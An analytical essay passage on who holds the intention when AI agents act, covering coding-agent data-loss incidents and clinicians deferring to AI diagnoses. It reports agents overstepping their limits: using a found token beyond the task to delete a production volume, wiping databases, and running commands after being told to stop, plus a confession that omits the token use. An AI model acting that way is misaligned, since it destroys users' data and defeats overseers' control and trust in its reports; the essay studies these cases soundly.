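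So a pair can reach a verdict that neither member holds, but whether the pair *intends* anything depends on how best to explain its conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the main reply to Pettit: if each member intends to keep the group's judgements consistent, then the members' own intentions explain the consistency without a group mind. The engineer might well have such an intention. Ludwig notes that a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, provided that the members judge independently and are each right more often than not. If three voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. The engineer could therefore sensibly intend to follow the premise votes even when she expects to disagree with the outcome, as a voter on the losing side intends to abide by an election. But her two agents may not judge independently if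 they run on the same model.

An automated vote complicates this reply. If the agents have no intention to keep the group consistent, and a script counts the votes and starts the migration while the engineer is away, then nobody's present intention keeps the group consistent. The script and the intentions of whoever wrote it are still enough to explain the consistency, though a defender of group minds could take the case as support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the reply makes strong assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality, but those assumptions look safer when the group's whole procedure is a short script.

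The engineer and her agent had no procedure on the night of the deletion. She gave one instruction, and the agent issued a series of commands. The discursive dilemma therefore gives no reason to say that the pair decided to delete the volume.

### Functional hybrid collective agents

A more direct case for the pair comes from *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), which argues that people and AI systems can together form "functional hybrid collective agents", even if the AI component is not conscious. It sets three criteria:

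1. Goal alignment: the components share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together. This has to go deep, with the AI system consistently serving people's core values and long-term interests in different contexts.
2. Functional complementarity: each component contributes abilities that the other lacks, so that together they can do what neither could do alone.
3. Stable interactivity: they work together persistently and reliably, adapting to each other and recovering from errors.

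The article also requires what it calls strong equivalence, which means that continuous feedback in both directions must bind the processes of the person and the AI system into a single system. Working in parallel and producing good results is not enough. The people in such a system, unlike the cells of a body, remain agents themselves and keep control of its goals.

When the engineer and an assistant spent an afternoon redesigning a database, they complemented each other, and the assistant worked towards the goal she had set. But one afternoon is too short to show that the assistant would serve her long-term interests in different contexts, and their interaction was stable only until she closed the session. If she continues the next day with a different company's model, it is not obvious whether she and that model form the same collective agent.

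A hospital that has used an assistant for six years does much better. Suppose the assistant ranks scans by urgency for the radiologists, who report its mistakes and learn which rankings to distrust. The supplier corrects the model, and a committee sets the longest time that an urgent scan may wait. This seems to satisfy all three criteria. Over the six years, however, most of the radiologists have left and the supplier has replaced the model twice, so no radiologist and assistant have formed a stable pair for nearly that long. The committee, the rules and the records have lasted, but they belong to the hospital.

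One objection is that the criteria admit too much. Read loosely, they include a driver and a satellite navigation system, which share a destination, complement each other and may work together for years. The article discusses a similar case, a scholar who relies on Google and Wikipedia, and accepts that it would be absurd to count their servers as part of her mind. It therefore requires a component to be inseparable from the system's processing and indispensable to it. That would exclude the navigation system, but it would also exclude the hospital's assistant if the hospital could switch suppliers over a weekend. Medical diagnosis is the article's main illustration of complementarity, yet the article also says that diagnostic AI can match doctors' recommendations but lacks strong equivalence. A strict reading of the criteria therefore leaves few clear examples of any kind.

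Goal alignment has a deeper problem, because it presupposes the aims it is supposed to explain. According to the article, AI systems lack the mental representations and value judgements that sharing a goal would ordinarily require, so goal alignment there means only specifying the right values and making sure that the system follows them. If the engineer specifies the values, the goal is hers, and the assistant is a reliable means of pursuing it. If the assistant does have goals of its own, then she and the assistant have matching goals, and the question is again whether they share an intention. Neither case produces an aim that belongs only to the pair. In the discursive dilemma, by contrast, the group reaches a new verdict because its members disagree.

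The article's flood rescue example has the same difficulty. Human operators and autonomous drones must choose between evacuating civilians and tackling a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI component departs from the protocol and puts evacuation first. The article presents this as genuine agency, on the grounds that the system is committed to the rescue and not to the protocol. But the engineer's agent also departed from the expected route when it met an obstacle. We can tell whether a departure serves or defeats a common goal only if we already know what the people involved wanted.

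The combination also does not hold an intention merely because it does something that neither component would do alone. In another of the article's examples, a hiring committee uses an AI system whose training data contain old biases. The members stop questioning its ratings of applicants, and the results are more discriminatory than their own judgement would have been. The article calls this a genuine emergent property of the combined system. That may be right, but an emergent property can be a fault that serves nobody's purpose. The committee need not have wanted to discriminate, and it would be strange to infer that the combined system did.

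Suppose that some pair does pass every test. The customers who lost their data will want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again, but the pair has no assets and no standing procedure for investigating itself. The engineer can speak for herself and the assistant can produce an apology, but neither has been authorised to speak for the pair. Customers would therefore gain very little from establishing that the intention was the pair's. The pair may still have had an intention, since a toddler can intend to throw a cup without being able to pay for it.

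### When the organisation is the better candidate

A company or hospital is a better candidate than the pair for holding the intention when it had the aim before this person and this assistant took up the work, and would keep the aim if it replaced either of them. It also needs a way of making decisions, recording them and holding itself to them later. These requirements distinguish the organisation from the pair, whereas List and Pettit's minimal conditions for agency, which a robot that rights fallen cylinders can meet, would not.

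Suppose the engineer's company had an infrastructure committee that decided in January that agents should clear the test environments every Friday. The committee voted on each condition separately, recorded the results and has followed them since. An engineer who starts the Friday run carries out the company's intention but need not share it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student who benefits when the United States increases funding for physics research to win the space race. The student cares about a career and a mortgage but not at all about the space race. Likewise, the engineer might start the run only because it is on her list for Friday.

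The company's intention extends only as far as its decisions. If the committee discussed credentials and decided that agents could use any key they found, then doing so was part of the company's plan, whatever the engineer thought. If nobody raised the matter, using the key was part of neither the company's plan nor the engineer's.

A group does not have intentions of its own just because it is a company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to credit something with a mind if someone else's attitudes explain everything it does. In a start-up whose founder makes every decision, "the company intended it" may just mean that the founder did.

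The original case had no committee or Friday policy, and the engineer decided for herself that the test environment needed clearing. Her employer had given her the agent and access to the cloud account. That may be a good reason for the employer to compensate the customers, but it is not evidence that the employer intended the deletion.

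## Whose intention is at work when a coding agent destroys data?

The engineer and her storage volume are invented, but something very similar happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the test environment. The agent found a token (a secret key) in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. This erased the live database in nine seconds. The engineer's instruction called for some deletions, but nobody at PocketOS had asked for any.

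Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees with Crane's about the token and the command, but not about whether Crane could have created a token with narrower permissions. Crane, who had made this one to manage web domains, says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when he believed he had lost three months of bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

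Two other cases come from individual developers' Reddit posts. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a personal website in July 2026. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. The developer has since removed the Reddit post, but SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* summarises what went wrong.

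| | PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 48,218 files, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person asked for | A routine task in the test environment | New comparison pages for a website, with repairs to the database where needed | Repairs to software that analyses stock-options data, including a rebuilt test environment |
| What the agent could reach | The project's files, one of which contained the token | The live database, the code and a command line | The developer's Windows machine, including the live files |
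| What means the agent chose | Deleting a volume to fix the credential mismatch | A comparison command that erases one of the databases it uses | A clean-up script that it wrote itself |
| What the person saw or approved | No request to confirm the deletion | Progress reports; the developer had approved running commands in advance | A run that left under two minutes to step in |
| What the person said afterwards | Cursor, Railway and the backup system had all failed | The model had wiped the database within ten minutes | "This can't be real" |
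| What the agent wrote afterwards | A list of the rules it had broken | That the loss was its fault | "I broke something" |

The developer's comment in the July case comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), and the agent's apology in the September case comes from Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026).

### Misreading the surroundings

Windows has links called junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere. The September agent's script treated them as ordinary folders and followed them out of the test environment into the developer's live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss to this error in the script. The script deleted about 468 files a second, so the agent was not deciding about any particular file. If the agent intended anything, it intended to clear out the test environment,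 and the script treated the live files as part of it. Similarly, someone emptying a shed in the dark might walk through a connecting door and start emptying the neighbour's garage, believing it was still the shed.

The July case is harder to interpret. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and ran a command that compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma replays every past change in a disposable "shadow database". Prisma wipes this database at the start of each run without a confirmation prompt, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables.

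Antipov concludes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command is also consistent with the agent knowing which database it was using but not knowing that Prisma would wipe it. In the first case the agent meant Prisma to wipe a database and was wrong about which one, while in the second it meant only to compare two structures. Whatever the agent wrote before it ran the command would be better evidence of its intention than the command.

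People make the same mistake. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's help forum, azarapersi reports running this command with the address of a live business database in the same place. The post mentions no agent. In Davidson's terms, azarapersi intentionally ran the command and unintentionally erased the data, and both descriptions are of one act by one person. The website's developer never ran the command. They intentionally connected an agent to the live database and let it run commands by itself. "Erasing 22 tables" describes what the developer did only if the agent was more like a torpedo than like Smith with his gun.

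In both cases, though, the intention was harmless, whoever held it. The remaining questions are about care, namely whether the developer should have given the agent a copy to work on and whether a tool should erase whatever database it receives.

### Taking an unauthorised route

The PocketOS incident also involved a misreading, if the agent's later explanation is right. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. But that guess cannot explain why the agent went looking for a token in a file unrelated to its task.

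Whether the agent was authorised to use the token depends on whether authorisation comes from Railway's system or from Crane. The token was valid for everything in the Railway account, and Abdelwahab points out that the system carried out the request as it would have any other. Crane had meant the token only for web domains. An agent that treats whatever a system accepts as permitted would see nothing wrong with using the token. A new employee who found the office manager's keys in a drawer would usually know not to use them, even if they opened every door.

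The agent can fairly be said to have intended to use the token and delete the volume, since it did both to get past the obstacle. An investigator could check this by rerunning the task with the credential mismatch already fixed and seeing whether the agent leaves the volume alone. Crane, however, intended neither. He wanted the task finished, but he had written project rules to rule out some ways of finishing it.

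Railway's account is not entirely consistent about whether the agent had an intention. Abdelwahab attributes one to it when he writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but in the next sentence he writes that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do, which comes close to denying that anyone had one. He also contrasts agents with people, who know why they are running a command. But eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a Railway customer trying to fix a conflict between two volumes by removing one had used the same call and deleted the wrong one (*PostgresSQL Volume lost*, 2026). The customer knew why they were running the command and still lost the live data. Unlike the agent, though, the customer had the right to delete the volumes.

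The means can also come from someone other than the person or the agent. Madden describes an agent that received a request about one field in a database and dropped 87 tables. When a warning stops such a command, the tool's error message often names the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to make the command succeed uses that option. The people who wrote the message suggested that step, but they wrote it for users who knew which database they were connected to. They intended the override to be available, but they didn't intend those 87 tables to be deleted.

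### Breaking an instruction

The best-known case of disobedience is from July 2025, when an agent made by the coding company Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Madden mentions it as one of a series. Crane lists another case, from December 2025, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then immediately ran more commands. Crane was in dispute with Cursor when he compiled his list, but he reports that a member of Cursor's team had publicly acknowledged the fault.

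Instructions of this kind are the strongest evidence against the idea that the intention was the person's. The engineer had no intention about keys, whereas the Cursor user intended the agent to stop and had plainly said so. Someone can be at fault for what they have forbidden, for instance if they leave the means of doing it available, but it makes little sense to say that they intended it.

It is less clear that the agent intended to disobey. A person who says "understood" and then does the opposite is usually defiant or not listening. An agent may say it only because that is the usual reply to such an instruction, and saying it may have no effect on the commands that follow. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap in small models between what they promised and what they could do. According to Crane, Cursor's employee called the episode a bug in the enforcement of Plan Mode, a setting meant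 to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. That description leaves open what the agent intended and treats the user's instruction as something the software should have enforced regardless.

PocketOS is a less clear example of disobedience than Crane suggests. The agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Anyone who understood the point of the rule would apply it to volumes too, and the agent wrote afterwards that deleting one was far worse. So the agent violated the rule's purpose but arguably not its wording. A code freeze is similarly ambiguous, because an agent might take it to cover code but not data, whereas the instruction "Do not run anything" clearly covers both.

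### What the rival answers make of these cases

Many people who read about PocketOS online blamed Crane alone. Baba Aissa (2026) uses one such comment as a headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It is entirely this guy's fault"). The comment could be right about blame even though Crane intended nothing worse than finishing a task, because leaving a powerful token in a file can be careless without being part of a plan to delete a database. The person-only answer explains whose intention was behind the goal in each of the three cases in the table, and behind the decision to let the agent pursue it, but it doesn't explain the token, the script or the choice of shadow database.

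The extended mind thesis supports Crane more than it supports his critics. His project rules were written commitments, much like an entry in Otto's notebook. If they count as part of his mind, he was committed to agents not guessing even while he was thinking about something else. The agent's act would then conflict with an intention of his stored in the project it was working on. The token was also in his files, but he had endorsed it for only one purpose, so its presence there does not make every use of it his.

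A shared intention is most plausible in the July case, because the developer was following the agent's reports for at least part of the session and both were working on the website's database. If they did share an intention to repair it, the wipe would be a botched attempt to carry out that intention, as when one of two painters opens the wrong tin. They would not have intended the wipe together. A shared intention would explain why the developer might reasonably feel let down, but not who meant to do what.

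Treating the agent and user as one system adds little here, but treating a company as a group agent helps explain the PocketOS case. Railway had a settled policy that its programming interface would carry out any authenticated deletion at once, and its customers' automated scripts relied on that. When the customer who had deleted the wrong volume asked for help in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee quoted documentation saying that such a deletion was permanent, and explained that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's website. Railway therefore intended deletions like the one at PocketOS to happen immediately, but it did not intend that particular deletion, just as a train operator can intend its trains to leave on time without intending that a given passenger miss one.

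All these answers agree that nobody in the three cases, including the agent, appears to have intended to destroy the live data.

### Is a confession evidence of an earlier intention?

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, that nobody had asked it to delete anything, and that it had decided to do so on its own. Crane presents this reply as an admission "on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns readers to be cautious about details a chatbot reports about itself.

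The caution is justified because the agent wrote the reply after the event, in answer to a question that assumed it had done something wrong. It could draw on the rules and the session, and anyone could check most of its confession against them, for example that nobody had instructed it to delete anything and that it had not opened Railway's documentation. But the agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would stay within the test environment, which is a claim about its state beforehand. This claim matters most for intention, and it is also the easiest to make up after seeing the outcome.

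The reply, as Crane quotes it, also leaves out the token, although the agent's search of an unrelated file for a key is the best evidence that it went beyond its task. A person confessing in earnest would probably have started there. The agent instead compares its conduct with the rules it had been given, which is roughly what one would expect from a summary of the session written to sound contrite.

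To test how much such a confession adds, an investigator could give a different model the interaction log, cut off just before the confession, and ask it why "it" deleted the volume. If it wrote much the same confession, including the claim to have guessed, the original would add no evidence about the agent's earlier state beyond the log. If only the original model reported the guess, and did so however the investigator phrased the question, that would be some reason to take the report seriously. Plans and reasoning that the agent wrote before the deletion would still be better evidence, because the agent could not have fitted them to the outcome.

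The July agent's message is slightly stronger evidence. According to Antipov, the agent went from sending routine reports to saying that it had to stop and check for damage, and then admitted that the database was gone and that it was to blame. It seems to have done so without being asked. Training may explain much of the wording, but the agent also stopped, and an agent that had been trying to empty the live database would have had no reason to stop once it was empty.

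An apology can also misdescribe the kind of mistake that was made. In another case, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent said "Sorry, typo" after mistaking the user's home directory for a temporary backup. A typo is a slip in carrying out a sound plan, as when Anscombe's shopper has the right list but picks up the wrong tin. Mistaking one directory for another is an error in the plan itself, like having the wrong list. The agent may well have made both mistakes, one after the other, but it apologised only for the more excusable one.

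An agent's apology can still be useful. The July developer learned of the loss from the agent's message and could start looking for backups. That is a reason to want agents to report damage promptly, whether or not their reports show what they meant to do.

### "User-initiated actions"

Companies also describe these events afterwards, and they have a good deal to gain from how they do so. When azarapersi begged for help with the erased business database, Railway's automated reply was that the company could not restore data lost to "user-initiated actions". That phrase was true of the command, but it described the loss by its first cause and left out the tool that erased the database without requiring confirmation.

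With an agent in between, the phrase becomes harder to apply. In a statement quoted in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that somebody had "granted" a token with full permissions. "Customer" implies that Crane was responsible for the agent. "Rogue" implies that he couldn't control it, which would normally make him less responsible. "Granted" conflicts with Abdelwahab's account for Railway, in which the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane had not given the agent the token, although he had, knowingly or not, given the token its permissions.

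Prisma's post takes the opposite view. Madden calls these losses tool failures and criticises a long-standing attitude among makers of database tools that users who lose data have only themselves to blame. It is unusual for a toolmaker to write this, but it is less impressive because the post also advertises Prisma 8, a new version without a shadow database. Still, azarapersi's mistake supports him. If a person and an agent can each lose a database by putting the same address in the same field, the fault is unlikely to lie only in what either of them intended.

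"User error" fits some cases much better than others. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that Alexey Grigorev wanted two of his websites to share infrastructure. Claude advised against it, but he went ahead. Claude Code later wiped the setup, along with two and a half years of records. It is fair to call Grigorev's choice an error, since he had been warned, but it doesn't follow that he intended the deletion or that the agent's command was his.

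At PocketOS, more parties made errors. Crane kept a token without understanding what it allowed, and Railway had made that easy to misunderstand. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. If Railway had made this change a month earlier, Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon, even if the agent had searched for the same token and sent the same command for the same reasons.

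## Whose judgement is it when a clinician follows an AI recommendation?

In the coding incidents, an agent sent the command that destroyed the data. In most clinics that use AI assistants, the assistant only makes recommendations, and a clinician decides whether to follow them. If a doctor prescribes a drug because an assistant recommended it, prescribing the drug is plainly her intentional act, just as deleting the volume would have been the engineer's if she had run a proposed command herself. It is less clear whose judgement the prescription reflects, and the answer affects what she intended and how far she is at fault if the recommendation was wrong.

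### A ranked diagnosis and a course of steroids

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man sees a hospital doctor about stiff shoulders and hips, tiredness and a slight fever. A blood test shows inflammation, and the doctor suspects an infection. The hospital's AI assistant processes his notes and lists possible diagnoses, with polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory disease common at his age, first and infection fourth. The doctor reads the list, changes her mind and prescribes steroids, the usual treatment for polymyalgia. The man feels better for a few weeks. But he has endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining and valves, which can cause the same symptoms. The steroids hide the infection while it gets worse, and by the time another doctor finds it, one of his heart valves is badly damaged. His family doctor had mentioned a new heart murmur in a letter, but the letter was a scanned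 image that the assistant could not read.

In Davidson's terms, the doctor intentionally prescribed steroids and unintentionally left an infection untreated. That is true however she used the list, but she could have used it in very different ways to arrive at the prescription.

| How she used the recommendation | Her reason for the diagnosis | What she intended | What would have changed her mind |
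|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted it for reasons she had checked | The findings fit polymyalgia, and she had looked for signs of other diseases | To treat the polymyalgia that she judged he had | The letter about the murmur |
| Deferred to it with good grounds for trust | An audit found the assistant right in 94 of 100 similar cases | To treat the disease that the assistant had most probably identified | The letter, or learning that the assistant could not read scanned letters |
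| Accepted it unexamined | It was at the top of the list | To give the treatment that goes with the top entry | Perhaps only a different top entry |

If the clinician checked the reasons for the recommendation, the judgement is hers, even though the idea came from the assistant. She can still be wrong, since a careful examination can miss a faint murmur.

If she deferred, she took the diagnosis from the assistant but judged for herself that the assistant was worth trusting on a patient like this one. Doctors routinely rely on laboratory results and radiologists' reports in the same way. The weak point in her judgement is the audit, because if none of the 100 patients had a fever, their results were poor grounds for trusting the assistant about this man.

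If she accepted the top entry without examining it, she still intended to prescribe steroids. She could answer Anscombe's question "Why?", but she would soon have no further reasons to give. She resembles the engineer who clicks "approve" for the fifteenth time in ten minutes, except that she has a professional duty to think about each patient.

The prescription looks the same in all three cases. A hospital could tell them apart, at least roughly, by giving doctors invented patients and swapping the assistant's first and fourth entries. Doctors who check would mostly reach the same diagnosis with or without the swap. Those who accept entries unexamined would follow the swapped list. Those who defer would also follow it, unless they had reason to think the assistant was unreliable on that kind of patient.

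Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, describe a harder case. A clinician fundamentally disagrees with a system's recommendation but follows it anyway, because in her experience it has always been right. She has weighed her own opinion against the system's record and decided the record counts for more. She intends to give a treatment she would have rejected if working alone. Whether this was reasonable depends on how many cases "always" covers and how similar they were.

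### Wrong advice and trained physicians

Automation bias is relying too much on a machine's suggestion. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her to, in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The doctor in the example may have made both kinds of error. She prescribed the steroids, and she didn't order the blood cultures that might have revealed the infection.

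A randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how physicians respond to wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

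The newsletter writer Patel reports that three of the six cases contained errors, and that the physicians who received the errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other group. They also did 18.3 percentage points worse at putting the right diagnosis first. Patel gives the overall reduction as 14 points, which is more than the raw gap of 11.6 because it is statistically adjusted.

These averages understate how much a flawed suggestion affected the physicians who read it. If the whole raw gap came from the three flawed cases, the gap in those cases was about 23 points. If the physicians who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the gap among those who did was about 33 points. This rough estimate suggests that a course on AI and the freedom to ignore the advice gave limited protection.

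The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. The study was also small, and GPT-4o was an old model by the end of 2026.

The scores also don't show that the physicians were biased. Someone who knows that a model is usually right, and follows it when she has no strong view of her own, will sometimes make a mistake as a result. Deferring may still be reasonable despite those mistakes. The researchers had made half of one group's cases misleading, which is probably far more than anyone in the group had reason to expect. Patel attributes the result to neurobiology, but the trial measured answers to written cases, and those would look much the same if the physicians had reasonably relied on a model that turned out to be wrong.

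### The cost of ignoring good advice

A doctor can do as much harm by overriding an assistant as by following it. Suppose the man did have polymyalgia, but the doctor dismissed the assistant's ranking and gave him weeks of antibiotics. The man would have stayed in pain needlessly, and some patients with polymyalgia also develop an inflammation of the arteries that can blind them if untreated.

An earlier trial suggests that physicians often fail to benefit from a good model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians a set of difficult cases in late 2023. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Some physicians may have seen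 the right answer and rejected it. Others may never have got it, because they had to write their own prompts, while the researchers wrote a careful one for testing GPT-4 alone.

The gap between doctors and AI systems has since grown, at least in simulations. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which the company announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In MAI-DxO, several AI agents act like a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and argue over possible diagnoses. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives the main results:

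| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases from US emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

The physicians were generalists. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the specialists or multidisciplinary teams who would normally handle very hard cases did not take part. It also attributes much of the system's improvement to the underlying models, the best of which were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation could not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on research with real patients.

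The study compared an AI system with physicians, but did not test how the system's advice affected physicians' performance. It therefore bears on whether a doctor has good grounds to defer. If the system and a physician with references make their mistakes independently, then on the very hard cases only the system would be right 53% of the time (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician 6% of the time (0.36 × 0.17). When exactly one of them was right, it would be the system about nine times out of ten. On the emergency cases, it would be the system about four times out of five. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, the odds favour the system even more.

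A generalist who overrode such a system on a hunch would usually make things worse. The best reason to override a very accurate assistant is probably a specific fact that it lacked. In the simulation, the doctor and the system could obtain the same information about the patient, but in the steroid case only the doctor could have read the letter about the murmur. A doctor who accepts the assistant's answers without examining them is unlikely to notice such a fact.

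### The independent-review test

US law treats some of this software as a medical device and exempts the rest. The FDA's guidance, which it issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old, explains the exemption. Software escapes regulation as a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It is not meant to process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
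3. It is meant to support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that a developer describe in plain language how it built and validated the software, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected data for the patient. A note beside the ranking with the words "1 scanned letter not read" might have saved the man's heart valve.

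The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble may fall outside the FDA's active oversight, but software that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours does not. The law firm Covington complains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". Cooley, another law firm, argues in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA's evidence on automation bias is thin. The trial in Pakistan provides some evidence that physicians follow wrong advice, but it did not test whether urgency makes them more likely to do so.

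The fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do, not on what she does. An assistant can meet it even if half the doctors in a hospital accept its top entry without reading further. The physicians in Pakistan were able to check and reject any suggestion, and many of them still made errors.

The criterion also fits awkwardly with well-grounded deference, since a doctor who defers is relying primarily on the recommendation. There is a sensible reason to regulate software that invites this, because when a doctor doesn't check the medical reasons and catch mistakes herself, somebody else has to make sure the software is accurate. The philosopher Alex London, whom Bleher and Braun discuss, argues that tested accuracy should matter more in medical AI than explanations, which can themselves mislead. Doctors' own decisions also mix experience, association and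 evidence in ways they often can't explain. If London is right, an assistant that regulators have tested thoroughly may be safer, even if no doctor can review its recommendations, than one that gives a persuasive explanation for a wrong answer.

### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Doctors deciding whether to override an AI assistant may also consider how a court would judge the decision. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four descriptions of a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who had accepted the advice more leniently than those who had rejected it. When it recommended non-standard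 care, participants were not similarly lenient towards physicians who had rejected the advice.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer had failed in the duty of care. In the brain bleed case, 56% said yes when no AI system was involved, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the system had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The 73% fell to 49% when participants were told that half of the system's positive findings were false alarms.

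These participants read short descriptions, heard no witnesses and did not deliberate as a jury would. They also knew that the patient had come to harm, while a doctor has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. Still, the results give doctors a reason, unrelated to the patient, to follow an assistant. A doctor who prescribes steroids partly to avoid a lawsuit has a further aim that the prescription does not reveal. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests a way to find that aim, which is to ask whether she would have prescribed the same drug if she had been certain that nobody could sue her.

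More encouragingly, people who knew the system's false-alarm rate were more willing to accept that a competent radiologist might disagree with it. A hospital that records an assistant's error rates therefore helps its doctors decide when to defer to it, and may also help them defend a decision not to.

### From every prescription to a weekly sample

In the steroid case, a doctor stands between the recommendation and the patient. A pilot scheme in Utah removes the doctor in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of topical treatments.

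For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it takes effect. She can check it herself, defer to the AI, or accept it without examining it. As in the hospital, what she intends depends on which of these she does.

Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. She can still stop or change a treatment, but her review comes too late to make the original prescription her intentional act, just as the engineer read the log too late to make the deletion hers.

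After that, a physician checks a weekly sample, and no physician has to see most of the prescriptions. Suppose the system writes 200 in a week, two of them are wrong and the physician reads 20 at random. She has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. Over several months, the company could use samples like this to tell whether the system is getting worse, but they are not a medical judgement about the other 180 patients that week.

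Nolla Health is then the best candidate to hold an intention, at least a general one. It has a settled plan to treat people with acne from a fixed list of treatments, and the plan would continue if any one physician were replaced. It has no intention about a particular patient's cream unless somebody there looks at the case. Whether the AI system has an intention is as uncertain as it was for the coding agent. The arrangement is easier to defend for acne creams than for steroids, because the list is short and most mistakes should be mild and reversible.

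The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts twelve months and states that it does not endorse the company's use of AI. It relaxes certain state rules for the company, but anyone the system physically harms keeps their remedies under any law the agreement does not waive. A patient with a burned face would not have to show that a physician had judged the prescription correct. Utah has also avoided the FDA's distinction between recommendations that a professional can review and those she can't. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device whether or not a professional can review them.

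### Many hands and a wristband

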